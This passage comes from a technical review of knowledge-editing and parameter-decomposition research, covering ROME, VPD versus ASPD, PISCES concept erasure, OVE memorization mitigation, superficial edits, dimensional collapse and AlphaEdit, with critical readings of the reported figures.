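The step from one edit to many has a separate problem. The proof treats the disturbances from different edits as independent, so the variance of the combined disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits, and its typical size should grow only with the square root of that number. With the same figures, this gives a budget of about 85 edits, not 13, and makes the budget proportional to d instead of √d. A budget of 13 would require the disturbances to point in the same direction instead of partly cancelling.

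The assumptions also fit real models poorly. For d = 4,096 and c = 1.10, the ceiling on overlap is 0.017. GPT-J's residual stream has the same width, but the twenty largest overlaps that Hu and colleagues list for its first layer are all at least 0.07, and fourteen of them are 1.00. The comparison is approximate because their measure rescales the keys by C, but a ceiling on every pair rules out heavy tails like this one.

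The theorem also assumes a square matrix and counts the dimensions of the residual stream, but ROME edits the MLP down matrix, whose keys are patterns over the neurons. Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, and n/d = 2.1 implies only about 8,600 features. The keys for that many features could all be at right angles to one another, in which case the argument would set no limit.

Guo reports that the predictions agree well with experiments. In Llama-2 7B, 91 per cent of unrelated facts survived 10 ROME edits and 84 per cent survived 15, and the observed budgets for five other models were close to the predicted ones. But Guo calibrates τ to the point where the loss of unrelated facts becomes measurable, so the match for Llama-2 7B is partly a result of that calibration.

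The prediction is less accurate for MEMIT, a method that spreads edits over several layers. The formula allows about 38 edits. According to the text of the thesis, retention stays above 90 per cent until about 25 edits, but its table shows 90 per cent after 15 edits and 84 per cent after 25.

Guo describes the budget as a design guideline and accepts that some sequences of edits will do harm sooner than others. Even as a guideline, a count of edits doesn't account for which facts the editor changes. One edit to Mayakovsky in the first layer of GPT-J would also apply in full to Bukovsky but would barely affect most other facts in the sample.

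## Component edits in larger pretrained models

The emoticon and German edits both changed Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model. Qwen-3-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, has about 120 times as many parameters, and repeating either edit there would first require equally specific components. When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on LessWrong in May 2026, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argued in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD breaks down on larger models, and they proposed a replacement called ASPD (Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition).

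### One sparse code for activations and weights

VPD trains mostly on the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal must pass back through every later layer to reach the matrix being studied. ASPD instead trains on the matrix's own output and uses the model's activations to choose among the many ways to split the matrix.

The method trains something like a sparse autoencoder (SAE). At each token position, an encoder turns the residual stream vector r into a long list of feature activations, of which 32 on average are above zero. The list has two uses. A decoder has to rebuild r from it, which keeps the features tied to what the activations represent. The same list also controls the weight parts, because part c is on when feature c is active and off otherwise. With s_c = 1 for "on" and s_c = 0 for "off", the parts have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix W:

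ŷ = Σ s_c u_c(v_c·x) ≈ Wx.

Training minimises the error in ŷ plus the error in rebuilding r, so an editor gets a feature for each part that indicates when that part is in use.

However, the on/off switches exist only in the decomposition, not in the model, and ASPD doesn't require the parts to add up to W. Suppose W is the single number 1, and the decomposition has two parts, each with u = 1 and v = 1. One is on for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Together they reproduce W's output exactly, because only one is on for any non-zero input, but they add up to 2. Subtracting the "positive" part from W leaves 0, which removes the output for negative inputs too.

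Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders and similar methods explain a network using functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to turn the explanation into a precise change to the weights. This objection partly applies to ASPD, although the ASPD paper tests deletions on the real weights.

### The deletion test

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the MLP up matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP down matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They used 24,576 parts for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the others, and trained every decomposition on 2 billion tokens. They then trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and used that SAE's features both as targets for the edits and to measure damage.

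They estimated each part's contribution to a target feature j as the product of two numbers. The first is the dot product of the part's write direction with the direction that the SAE reads for feature j. The second is the part's average activation on tokens where feature j is active, with the activation counted as zero wherever the decomposition switches the part off. They subtracted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 parts from the real weight matrix, ran the model on a million tokens, and averaged the results over 50 target features. They also tested edits that targeted sets of up to 50 features at once.

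Their localisation score is the share of the total change that lands on the target. If J is the set of target features and Δf_i is the change in feature i, then

localisation = Σ_{j in J} E|Δf_j| / (Σ_{j in J} E|Δf_j| + Σ_{i not in J} E|Δf_i|),

where E is the average over tokens on which at least one target feature is active. A score of 1 means that only the targets changed. If the target moves by 1 unit and all the other features together move by 19, the score is 0.05. They also report the ratio of this score to the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts from the same decomposition, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

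The comparison includes PD Transcoder, a transcoder treated as a way of splitting one matrix into parts. It uses the same vector to switch a part on and to read the input.

| Model | Method | Score, one feature | Ratio to random | Score, several features | Ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ASPD | 0.040 | 3.1 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 small | PD Transcoder | 0.049 | 3.0 | 0.027 | 2.4 |
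| GPT-2 small | VPD | 0.017 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ASPD | 0.013 | 2.7 | 0.008 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PD Transcoder | 0.012 | 4.3 | 0.008 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | VPD | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | ASPD | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.044 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | PD Transcoder | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | VPD | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.8 |

ASPD outperforms random deletion most on Qwen, by a factor of 6.7 for one feature and 11.1 for several. Even on Qwen, the other features change by a total of about 18 units for every unit of change in the target.

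The SAE has about 32 features active per token, and the target is one of them on every token that counts towards the single-feature score. As a rough benchmark, if a deletion changed all the active features equally and activated no new ones, the target's share would be 1/32, or about 0.03. ASPD scores less than twice this benchmark on Qwen and less than half of it on Gemma.

The ratios make ASPD's lead over the other methods look larger than the scores do. On Qwen, ASPD and PD Transcoder have almost the same score for one feature (0.053 and 0.050), but ASPD's ratio is nearly three times as high. Dividing each score by its ratio suggests that random deletions scored about 0.008 with ASPD's parts and about 0.02 with the other two methods' parts. ASPD's low figure may be a strength, since a part that writes something narrow should have little effect on an unrelated target. But an editor who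 has already chosen a part cares about the score, and ASPD's score on Qwen is about 2.6 times VPD's, not 7 or 14 times.

Cao and colleagues introduced the ratio because components with longer vectors make stronger edits. Edit strength mostly cancels out of the score anyway, because doubling every change doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Strength affects the score only when a stronger edit activates features that would otherwise have stayed inactive.

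Factors other than damage can also lower the score. SAEs often split one idea among several features, so an edit that weakens a "news" feature should also weaken closely related features, which the formula counts as non-targets. The scores also average over deletions of different sizes. Removing one well-chosen part might work better than the average suggests, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

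The test leaves out two kinds of off-target effect that mattered in the smaller model. It averages only over tokens where a target feature is active, so it wouldn't register a change to unrelated text, such as the effect of an emoticon edit on colons in code. This is a serious gap for ASPD because a permanent deletion also acts on tokens where the decomposition had switched the part off. The test also measures features only at the output of the edited matrix, so the score doesn't reflect what later layers do with the change or how the model's predictions are affected. The results show that ASPD can find parts that affect a chosen feature more than random parts do, but not that deleting those parts leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

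Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 parts, and tried a few edits with a more recognisable purpose. They used the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which earlier work had identified the attention heads that lead the model to answer "Mary". One head in layer 8 helps to keep the model from repeating "John". Deleting one query part and one key part strongly suppressed that head's characteristic attention pattern, which is good evidence that the two parts have the function identified in the decomposition. But this tested only one mechanism on one prompt, so it provides little evidence about side effects. Some parts were also broader than an editor would want. A head in layer 5 had a part for "token following a name" but none for "token after John", so deleting the broader part would presumably affect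 other names too.

### Whether the comparison with VPD was fair

The VPD results come from decompositions that Cao and colleagues trained themselves, under conditions quite different from those in the original work. They decomposed one matrix at a time instead of the whole model together, and used 2 billion tokens instead of about 13 billion. For Gemma and Qwen, the network that predicts causal importance had five layers and a width of 1,024, making it smaller than the original network, even though both models are far larger than the one in the original work. The weights on VPD's loss terms were identical for all three models, so they probably did not suit all three equally well.

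The scoring probably favours ASPD too. VPD selects parts that affect the final prediction and doesn't penalise activity that later layers ignore. The scoring still counts that activity as off-target change, because it uses an SAE trained on the matrix's immediate output. ASPD and PD Transcoder are trained to reproduce that same output, and they use the same kind of sparse encoder as the SAE. The SAE was trained separately, so it doesn't share features with either method, but their designs share assumptions about what a feature looks like.

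However, VPD also did badly on a test that doesn't use the SAE, in which a language model tries to pick the odd passage out and chance is 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, while ASPD scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. When Cao and colleagues ignored causal importance scores below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, VPD rose to 0.53 on GPT-2, almost level with PD Transcoder's 0.54, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen.

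The GPT-2 figure matches the result from Bushnaq and colleagues' own small model, so the competing implementation seems to work at a modest size and to have trouble only with the larger models. The cause could be the method itself, too little training, or settings that needed adjusting. Cao and colleagues checked one of these settings, the sparsity penalty, because VPD's parts were often active on far too many tokens. They added a rule that adjusted the penalty during training, but the results on the larger models stayed poor.

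The GPT-2 results also support the criticism of the scoring. VPD's parts were reasonably interpretable in GPT-2, but deleting them scored slightly worse than random on the localisation measure. Either interpretable parts can be poor targets for editing, or changes in activation features are the wrong way to judge them. Comparing next-token predictions before and after each deletion, as in the emoticon experiment, would help to distinguish these explanations.

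Cao and colleagues also tested VPD's constraints on PD Transcoder, a decomposition that normally lacks them. Requiring its parts to add up to the original weights lowered its single-feature ratio from 3.0 to 1.6 on GPT-2 and from 4.3 to 2.2 on Gemma, but hardly changed it on Qwen (2.5 to 2.6). Requiring the parts to survive random removals lowered the ratio on all three models, to 0.6 on GPT-2, 2.6 on Gemma and 1.0 on Qwen. They therefore left both requirements out of ASPD. They still think the removal requirement has value, because it is meant to produce parts that can be edited in any combination, but they aren't sure such parts are obtainable.

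Bushnaq and colleagues don't appear to have published a response as of early October 2026. Their claim in May that the approach was nearly ready for larger models came before these results and was based on a four-layer model. No one has published a successful use of VPD on a model the size of Qwen, and the one published failure comes from a rival's runs on single matrices.

### Editing what neurons write

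Any MLP can be decomposed much more simply, into its neurons. The output of the down matrix is a sum over neurons, Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the column of weights that it writes to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore gives a rank-one component of the matrix, which reads only that neuron's activation and writes in the fixed direction v_i. These components add up to the matrix exactly and take no training to find, but one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations.

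*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by removing only part of a neuron's write vector. Its method, PISCES, aims to erase everything a model knows about a concept such as Harry Potter or guns. The method uses an SAE trained on MLP outputs to find features that promote words related to the concept, and a person checks the final selection. It then runs the SAE's encoder on each neuron's write vector, as if the vector were an activation, to measure how much of each selected feature the vector contains. If the amount is large, the method sets it to a negative value and rebuilds the vector.

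For a single feature with direction w, this is close to a rank-one edit. If neuron i contains an amount m_i of the feature and the edit sets that amount to −n, the neuron's write vector changes by −(m_i + n)w, apart from a small reconstruction error. Since all the edited neurons change along w, their changes together form the matrix −w cᵀ, where c_i = m_i + n for an edited neuron and 0 for the rest. When the edited neurons fire, the edit shifts the layer's output away from the concept, in proportion to the sum of their activations weighted by c. Because the reconstruction errors add up, Gur-Arieh and colleagues change only the neurons that contain the feature most strongly.

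They tested the method on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with 50 questions about each concept. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on the erased concepts fell to 14 per cent of its original level. The model kept 84 per cent of its accuracy on similar subjects and 97 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The corresponding figures for RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the model, were 22, 77 and 92 per cent. The error margins of about 5 points on the first two measures overlap, so the clearest difference is on MMLU.

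The gap between 84 and 97 per cent is consistent with the algebra of off-target effects. Words connected with Harry Potter already have almost no probability in text about chemistry, so lowering it further changes little. Text about another series of fantasy novels probably activates some of the same neurons and uses some of the same words. A benchmark of general knowledge can therefore make a concept edit look more local than it is.

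### Three levels of side effects

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more systematically in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They wanted to stop a model from reciting passages of its training text. Their main test used 634 passages from the public training data of OLMo-7B. When given the text before each passage, the model closely reproduced the passage for 20 tokens. Their method, OVE, picks a word in the passage, finds a few neurons that help to predict it, and changes their write vectors to make that word less likely. It leaves the neurons' activations unchanged.

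Ideally the edit would change the score of one token and no other, but this is impossible when there are far more tokens than dimensions. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the unembedding directions, with the average direction subtracted, and let u_t be the column for token t. To request a change δ in how much a neuron writes towards t, OVE adds

Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u_t,

which is the least-squares compromise between making the requested change and leaving all the other tokens alone. The fraction of the request that it achieves is c_t = u_tᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u_t. If U has full rank, these fractions add up to the number of dimensions over the whole vocabulary, so in OLMo-7B they average 4,096/50,304, or about 0.08. A typical edit of this kind therefore gets less than a tenth of the change it requests, and other tokens' scores move as well.

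OVE compensates by aiming for a contribution 20 times as large as the original, in the opposite direction, which leaves 1 − 21c_t times the original contribution. If c_t = 0.03, the neuron still pushes towards the token at 37 per cent of its old strength, while at c_t = 0.2 it pushes against the token 3.2 times as strongly as it used to push towards it. In a version of OVE that edits only one position in each passage, all 28 passages with typical fractions below 0.05 were still recoverable afterwards, compared with 43 per cent of the 256 passages with typical fractions of at least 0.2. The main version therefore looks for words in the passage where a small change to the weights should have a large effect.

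Hakimi and colleagues counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using different ways of generating text, came close to the original. They measured side effects at three levels:

- In other contexts where an edited token is the correct next token, they counted how many of the original model's correct predictions became wrong.
- In random contexts, they measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models.
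- On standard tests, they measured the loss on Wikipedia text and accuracy on three sets of questions.

The table covers OLMo-7B, with the original weights restored after each passage. REVS, an earlier method, also edits write vectors but changes many more of them.

| Edit | Updates per passage | Passages still recoverable | Same-token predictions broken | KL on random text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
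| Delete the neurons' write vectors | 5 | 72% | 5% | 0.0015 |
| OVE, at most 5 updates | 5 | 24% | 19% | 0.0004 |
| OVE, at most 20 updates | 19 | 2% | 53% | 0.0023 |
| REVS | 376 | 32% | 4% | 0.0001 |

With five updates, OVE changed accuracy on the question sets by less than 0.4 percentage points, and the divergence on random text was tiny. Yet it broke nearly a fifth of the correct predictions in contexts where the right word was one of those edited. Only this last test, the most specific of the three, detects the damage, because any one word rarely appears in random text.

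The first two rows compare deleting neurons with giving the same neurons a new write direction. Deletion disturbed random text more than three times as much, presumably because it removes everything the neurons did. The new write vectors kept most of the neurons' other contributions but strongly suppressed one token, and did four times as much damage where that token was the right answer. Neither edit is more local in general, because replacing the write direction concentrates the damage on one token, while deletion spreads it over whatever else the neurons were doing.

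OVE suppressed passages better than REVS on OLMo-7B, but not on the other models. With five updates, OVE left 90 per cent of passages recoverable on OLMo-1B, 73 per cent on SmolLM-360M and 58 per cent on Llama2-7B, compared with 36, 14 and 14 per cent for REVS. But REVS seriously damaged Llama2-7B, with a divergence of 1.06 nats on random text, compared with 0.0024 for OVE. Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of the 634 OLMo-7B passages to develop OVE, which may have improved its results on that model. They also didn't tune REVS for each model, so the comparison could favour either method.

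They also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights between edits. The original model's perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, was 16.6. After 50 edits with five updates each, perplexity had risen by 1.3 and accuracy had fallen by at most 2.2 points. After 100 edits, perplexity had risen by 53 on average, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had fallen by 15 points. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 over the same 100 passages, but left 26 per cent of them recoverable, compared with 4 per cent for OVE.

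The average rise of 53 comes from three very different runs. Hakimi and colleagues used the same 100 passages in three different orders, and perplexity rose by 1.5, 49 and 108. The order matters because OVE computes each edit on the model as changed by the previous ones. If the edits had been fixed in advance, the order would have made no difference, since matrices add up to the same sum in any order.

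The formula suggests one way this could go wrong. Each request is proportional to how strongly the neuron currently pushes towards or against the token. With c_t = 0.2, the first edit turns a contribution of 1 into −3.2. If a later passage leads to the same neuron and token, and the neuron's activation is still positive, the next edit turns −3.2 into −15.4. Passage order affects which neurons the method picks, so it could also affect how often this happens. This explanation is a conjecture, but repeated edits clearly moved the weights a long way. After 100 passages, the total change was about four times as large for OVE as for REVS, even though OVE made far fewer updates.

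### Old answers that survive an edit

A local edit can also fail by changing too little. ROME and most of its successors alter MLP matrices, and other parts of the model may still support the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States gives the new answer when asked directly, but gives the old one if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

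Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and on versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They prefixed the original prompt with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of that answer, or a question containing it. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's edits succeeded on every direct prompt, but the old answer came back in 38 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the prefix. These rates don't show how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose test cases in which the problem occurred.

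To find the source, they ran the edited model with and without the prefix, and copied residual stream vectors from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying an early-layer vector at the end of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. Copying a late-layer vector at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one. The reversal disappeared when they switched off certain late attention layers. They then looked for attention heads whose output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent. Switching off those heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent.

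The next step brings singular vectors back in. For a single head, the SVD of its share of the attention output matrix writes the head's output as

z = Σ λ_i u_i, with λ_i = σ_i(v_i·x),

where x is the head's input to that matrix. Xie and colleagues set each λ_i to zero in turn and ranked the left singular vectors u_i by how much the old answer's probability fell. A head in Llama 3 8B has 128 dimensions, so the top 5 per cent is about six vectors. For one head in layer 27, the combined output of those vectors had the old answer among its five highest-scoring tokens in 64 per cent of cases, and the new answer in 5 per cent. The pattern was much weaker in some heads, with figures of 6 and 0 per cent for one in layer 23.

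This comparison is somewhat circular, since the vectors were chosen for their effect on the old answer. Removing the vectors while the model runs is a better test. The following results are for ROME edits, with the top 10 per cent of vectors removed from the selected heads.

| Model | Old answer, before | Old answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 49% | 16% | 23% |
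| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 51% | 12% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63% | 54% | 17% | 23% |

The vectors clearly contribute to the old answer's return, but even with them removed, the old answer is on average still more than twice as likely as the new one. In a related test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was supposed to have forgotten certain information, removing the top 10 per cent of vectors lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 54 to 29 per cent.

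Xie and colleagues interpret the vectors as encoding the original knowledge. A simpler explanation is possible because their prefixes contain the old answer. Late attention heads may be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt, in which case the singular vectors represent whatever name the heads copy and store no fact about the presidency. Xie and colleagues also found little sign of the old answer building up at the subject's name in the early layers, which fits this explanation fairly well. Repeating the test with an unrelated politician's name in the prefix would help distinguish the two explanations.

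The difference matters to anyone who wants to complete the edit by changing those vectors too. Xie and colleagues removed them only while the model processed the test prompts. They leave a permanent fix to future work and suggest changing the late attention layers as one possibility. If the vectors store a particular fact, deleting them permanently could complete the edit with few side effects, but if they carry names copied from the prompt, deleting them would also make the model worse at repeating a name it has just read, which much ordinary text requires.

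## Repeated edits and methods for limiting their side effects

An editor who corrects one fact will usually want to correct more later, and every new edit changes weights that earlier edits have already changed. Suppose someone makes T rank-one edits to the same matrix, and edit t has write direction aₜ and read direction bₜ. An unrelated input x then receives the sum of all the stray changes,

a₁(b₁·x) + a₂(b₂·x) + … + a_T(b_T·x).

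If every term has length 0.01 and the terms point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their sum after T edits has a length of about 0.01√T. That is 0.1 after 100 edits and 0.32 after 1,000. If the terms all point the same way, the length is 0.01T, which is 1 after 100 edits and 10 after 1,000. By the square law, the damage grows in proportion to T when the directions are random and to T² when they are the same.

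Real sequences of edits probably fall somewhere in between. Names share features, so edits about different people may well read some of the same directions. Many methods also calculate each edit on the already edited model, so an early error affects every later edit. In the tests of Output Vector Editing, the same 100 edits did mild or severe harm depending only on their order.

### Directions with little natural signal

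Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to what they call dimensional collapse. A model's internal vectors vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, where even a small shift can easily exceed the original signal.

To measure this, they run the model on n inputs, collect the vectors at one layer, subtract the average, and compute the SVD of the resulting matrix. The typical size of the signal along direction u_k is σ_k/√n, where σ_k is the singular value. If an edit shifts a vector by c_k along that direction, the relative change rate is

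R_k = √n|c_k|/σ_k.

For example, an edit that shifts a vector by 0.1 gives R_k = 0.01 along a direction with a typical signal of 10, and R_k = 10 along one with a typical signal of 0.01. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R_k in layer 30 was largest along the weak directions. Even a single edit often raised R_k above 1 in many directions. In the worst case Ren and colleagues describe, successive edits all push the same way and R_k grows in proportion to their number. They also find that the weak directions themselves move quickly as edits accumulate.

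The most extreme figures may be unreliable. In the seven layers that Ren and colleagues list for this model, the largest singular value is between 4 million and 128 million times the smallest. Single-precision arithmetic can't reliably resolve ratios above about 8 million, and five of the seven layers exceed that. Unless Ren and colleagues used double precision, the smallest singular values in those five layers are probably rounding error. However, the argument requires only a wide spread of signal sizes, so it doesn't depend on these extreme figures.

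A large R_k isn't harmful in itself, and Ren and colleagues claim only that weak directions are fragile, not that they are important. A later component with read direction v₂ receives (v₂·u_k)c_k, which depends on the absolute size of the shift and not on σ_k. The shift therefore matters only if later layers read the weak direction strongly. They might, because training may do little to keep a weight small when almost no signal reaches it, but this is a conjecture.

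They support the claim that distortion tracks lost ability with rank correlations between the median R_k and four test scores during sequential editing. Values in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The WISE method stores its edits in added parameters.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Reasoning from the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
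| MEMIT | −0.96 | (−0.42) | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | (−0.08) | (−0.49) | (−0.66) |
| AlphaEdit | (−0.20) | (0.64) | (0.03) | (0.35) |

The p-values imply only nine measurements per method. Distortion and forgetting both tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. AlphaEdit's scores stay fairly steady as edits accumulate, so there is little decline for R_k to correlate with. Comparing runs with the same number of edits but different amounts of distortion would be a much better test of whether distortion causes forgetting.

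Repeated edits can clearly reduce a model's abilities. On a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, ROME lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to nearly zero after 100, while AlphaEdit kept it close to the original. Ren and colleagues also tested SCR, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts relevant new facts into the prompt. After sequential edits to the same model, SCR averaged 60 out of 100 on the four measures, compared with 24 for AlphaEdit and 0.25 for ROME, but it made answers slower.

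### What accuracy tests miss

A system can also combine the two approaches by giving retrieved documents to an edited model, which must then weigh them against its stored knowledge. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether editing harms this judgement on unedited facts.

The main experiment made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the original model knew well. For each fact, Anand wrote one passage that agreed with the model's memory and three that contradicted it: a genuine update, a plain false claim, and a false claim with unsupported authority. The measure is the margin

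M = ln P(alternative answer) − ln P(remembered answer),

given the passage. A model that can tell the cases apart should have widely different margins for different facts. After editing, the margins bunched together. Anand reports this as a dispersion ratio, the standard deviation of the margins after editing divided by the standard deviation before.

Bunching isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every margin would leave every decision the same. Anand therefore ranked the decisions by margin and measured the error rate when the model answers only the cases with the largest margins. He averaged this rate over all cut-offs. The average rises only if the model makes more mistakes or its mistakes move up the ranking.

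| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Dispersion ratio | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random change of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Gently tuned LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

The dispersion ratios are for the plain false claims. General damage doesn't seem to explain the result, since random changes large enough to cut MMLU to 37.25 per cent raised the average error by only 0.088. Of the two usable editors, LoRA made the model less likely to accept claims in documents and MEMIT made it more likely, so an overall acceptance rate would have been a poor measure of the harm.

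Anand treats LoRA as the cleanest case because its MMLU score didn't change. But its perplexity nearly tripled, which means cross-entropy rose by about 1.08 nats, a serious loss. All the MMLU scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a sample of about 400 questions. The standard error for a sample that size is about 2.4 points, so an identical score doesn't rule out a modest loss. MEMIT looks like better evidence because its cross-entropy rose by only 0.16 nats.

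Anand saved the changes MEMIT had made to five MLP down-projection matrices and added different subsets of them back to the original model. Adding any one change alone gave a dispersion ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, which is almost no effect. Adding any four gave 0.79 to 0.85, and adding all five gave 0.62.

The square law predicts part of this. If five equal changes pushed the same way and the effect grew with the square of the total, one layer alone would produce 4 per cent of the full effect and four layers would produce 64 per cent. The measured figures are about 2 per cent on average for one layer and 39 to 55 per cent for four, so the effect builds up even faster than the square law predicts. Someone who checked each layer's change separately would have approved all five. The experiment doesn't imply that a single component edit, which is far smaller than 1,000 edits over five layers,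 would do this kind of harm. It does mean that edits which pass their tests one at a time, or one layer at a time, also need to be tested together.

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the harm from MEMIT, but not measuring it at all is worse. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested fell to chance accuracy on MMLU, while their edits still counted as 100 per cent successful. An edit usually counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a ruined model can pass while giving both answers almost no probability.

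In a final test with real retrieval, accuracy fell from 59 per cent to 45 per cent after editing with MEMIT and to 47 per cent with LoRA. Every query returned a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, so this was a stress test rather than ordinary use. On a Mistral model, the harm from LoRA varied threefold depending on the order of the edits, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

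### Projecting edits away from protected inputs

*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposes a remedy that restricts what an edit can read. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys whose outputs the editor wants to protect. The method looks for directions that none of these keys use. If q is an eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ with length one and eigenvalue λ, then

‖K₀ᵀq‖² = qᵀK₀K₀ᵀq = λ.

When λ = 0, q is therefore at right angles to every protected key. Put all such eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix Q and let P = QQᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along those directions and removes the rest, so PK₀ = 0. For any weight change ΔW,

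(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔW(PK₀) = WK₀.

The protected outputs stay exactly the same, however large ΔW is.

For a rank-one change a bᵀ, the projection gives a(Pb)ᵀ. It leaves the write direction alone and replaces the read direction b with Pb. To change the output for a key kₑ by r, the smallest projected edit is r(Pkₑ)ᵀ/‖Pkₑ‖², and another key kⱼ then receives

r × (kₑᵀPkⱼ)/(kₑᵀPkₑ).

This is ROME's interference formula with P in place of C⁻¹. ROME discounts the directions common in ordinary text, and AlphaEdit removes them.

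A three-dimensional example shows the limits of the guarantee. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so P keeps only the third coordinate. The editor wants to raise one output by 1 for kₑ = (2, 1, 1).

| Input | Change if the edit reads along kₑ | Change if it reads along Pkₑ |
|---|---|---|
| kₑ = (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), protected | 0.33 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), protected | 0.5 | 0 |
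| (1, 0, 1), unprotected | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2), unprotected | 0.33 | 2 |

The projection protects the two chosen keys and any weighted sum of them, but it increases the edit's side effects on the last two inputs. The edit must now make its entire change through the one remaining direction, which increases its effect on any unprotected input with a component in that direction.

Adding (1, 0, 1) to the protected set would make the edit impossible, because the three protected keys would span the whole space and P would be zero. Well before P reaches zero, less and less of kₑ survives the projection as protected keys are added. AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the update, so a first edit achieves only a fraction s/(s + λ) of the requested change, where s = ‖Pkₑ‖² and λ is now the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the edit achieves 80 per cent of the requested change when s = 4 and 20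 per cent when s = 0.25. Earlier edits also restrict later ones, because the method penalises changes to the facts it has already edited.

*AlphaEdit* takes the protected keys from 100,000 sampled facts and treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. This cutoff leaves more directions available for edits, but it makes the guarantee approximate rather than exact, because a protected key may have a small component along a direction whose eigenvalue was treated as zero.

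In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the method with the original code, matched its main results at 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000 edits. The figures below give the percentage of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
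| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this test, so at 5,000 edits all four models appear to have lost the edits completely. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unprotected space had filled up, but they didn't test this, and it doesn't easily explain why GPT-J recovered from 48 to 98 per cent, since further edits never free any space. GPT-J also declined only gradually on general language tests. Suresh and Hariharan accept that the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation, and the drop could be one too.

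The results at 2,000 edits are more informative about the guarantee. Llama 3 8B's score on questions about other subjects with the same relation fell from 89 to 69 per cent, and GPT-J's fell from 83 to 76 per cent. These questions are the inputs most likely to share directions with an edited fact without being in the protected sample.

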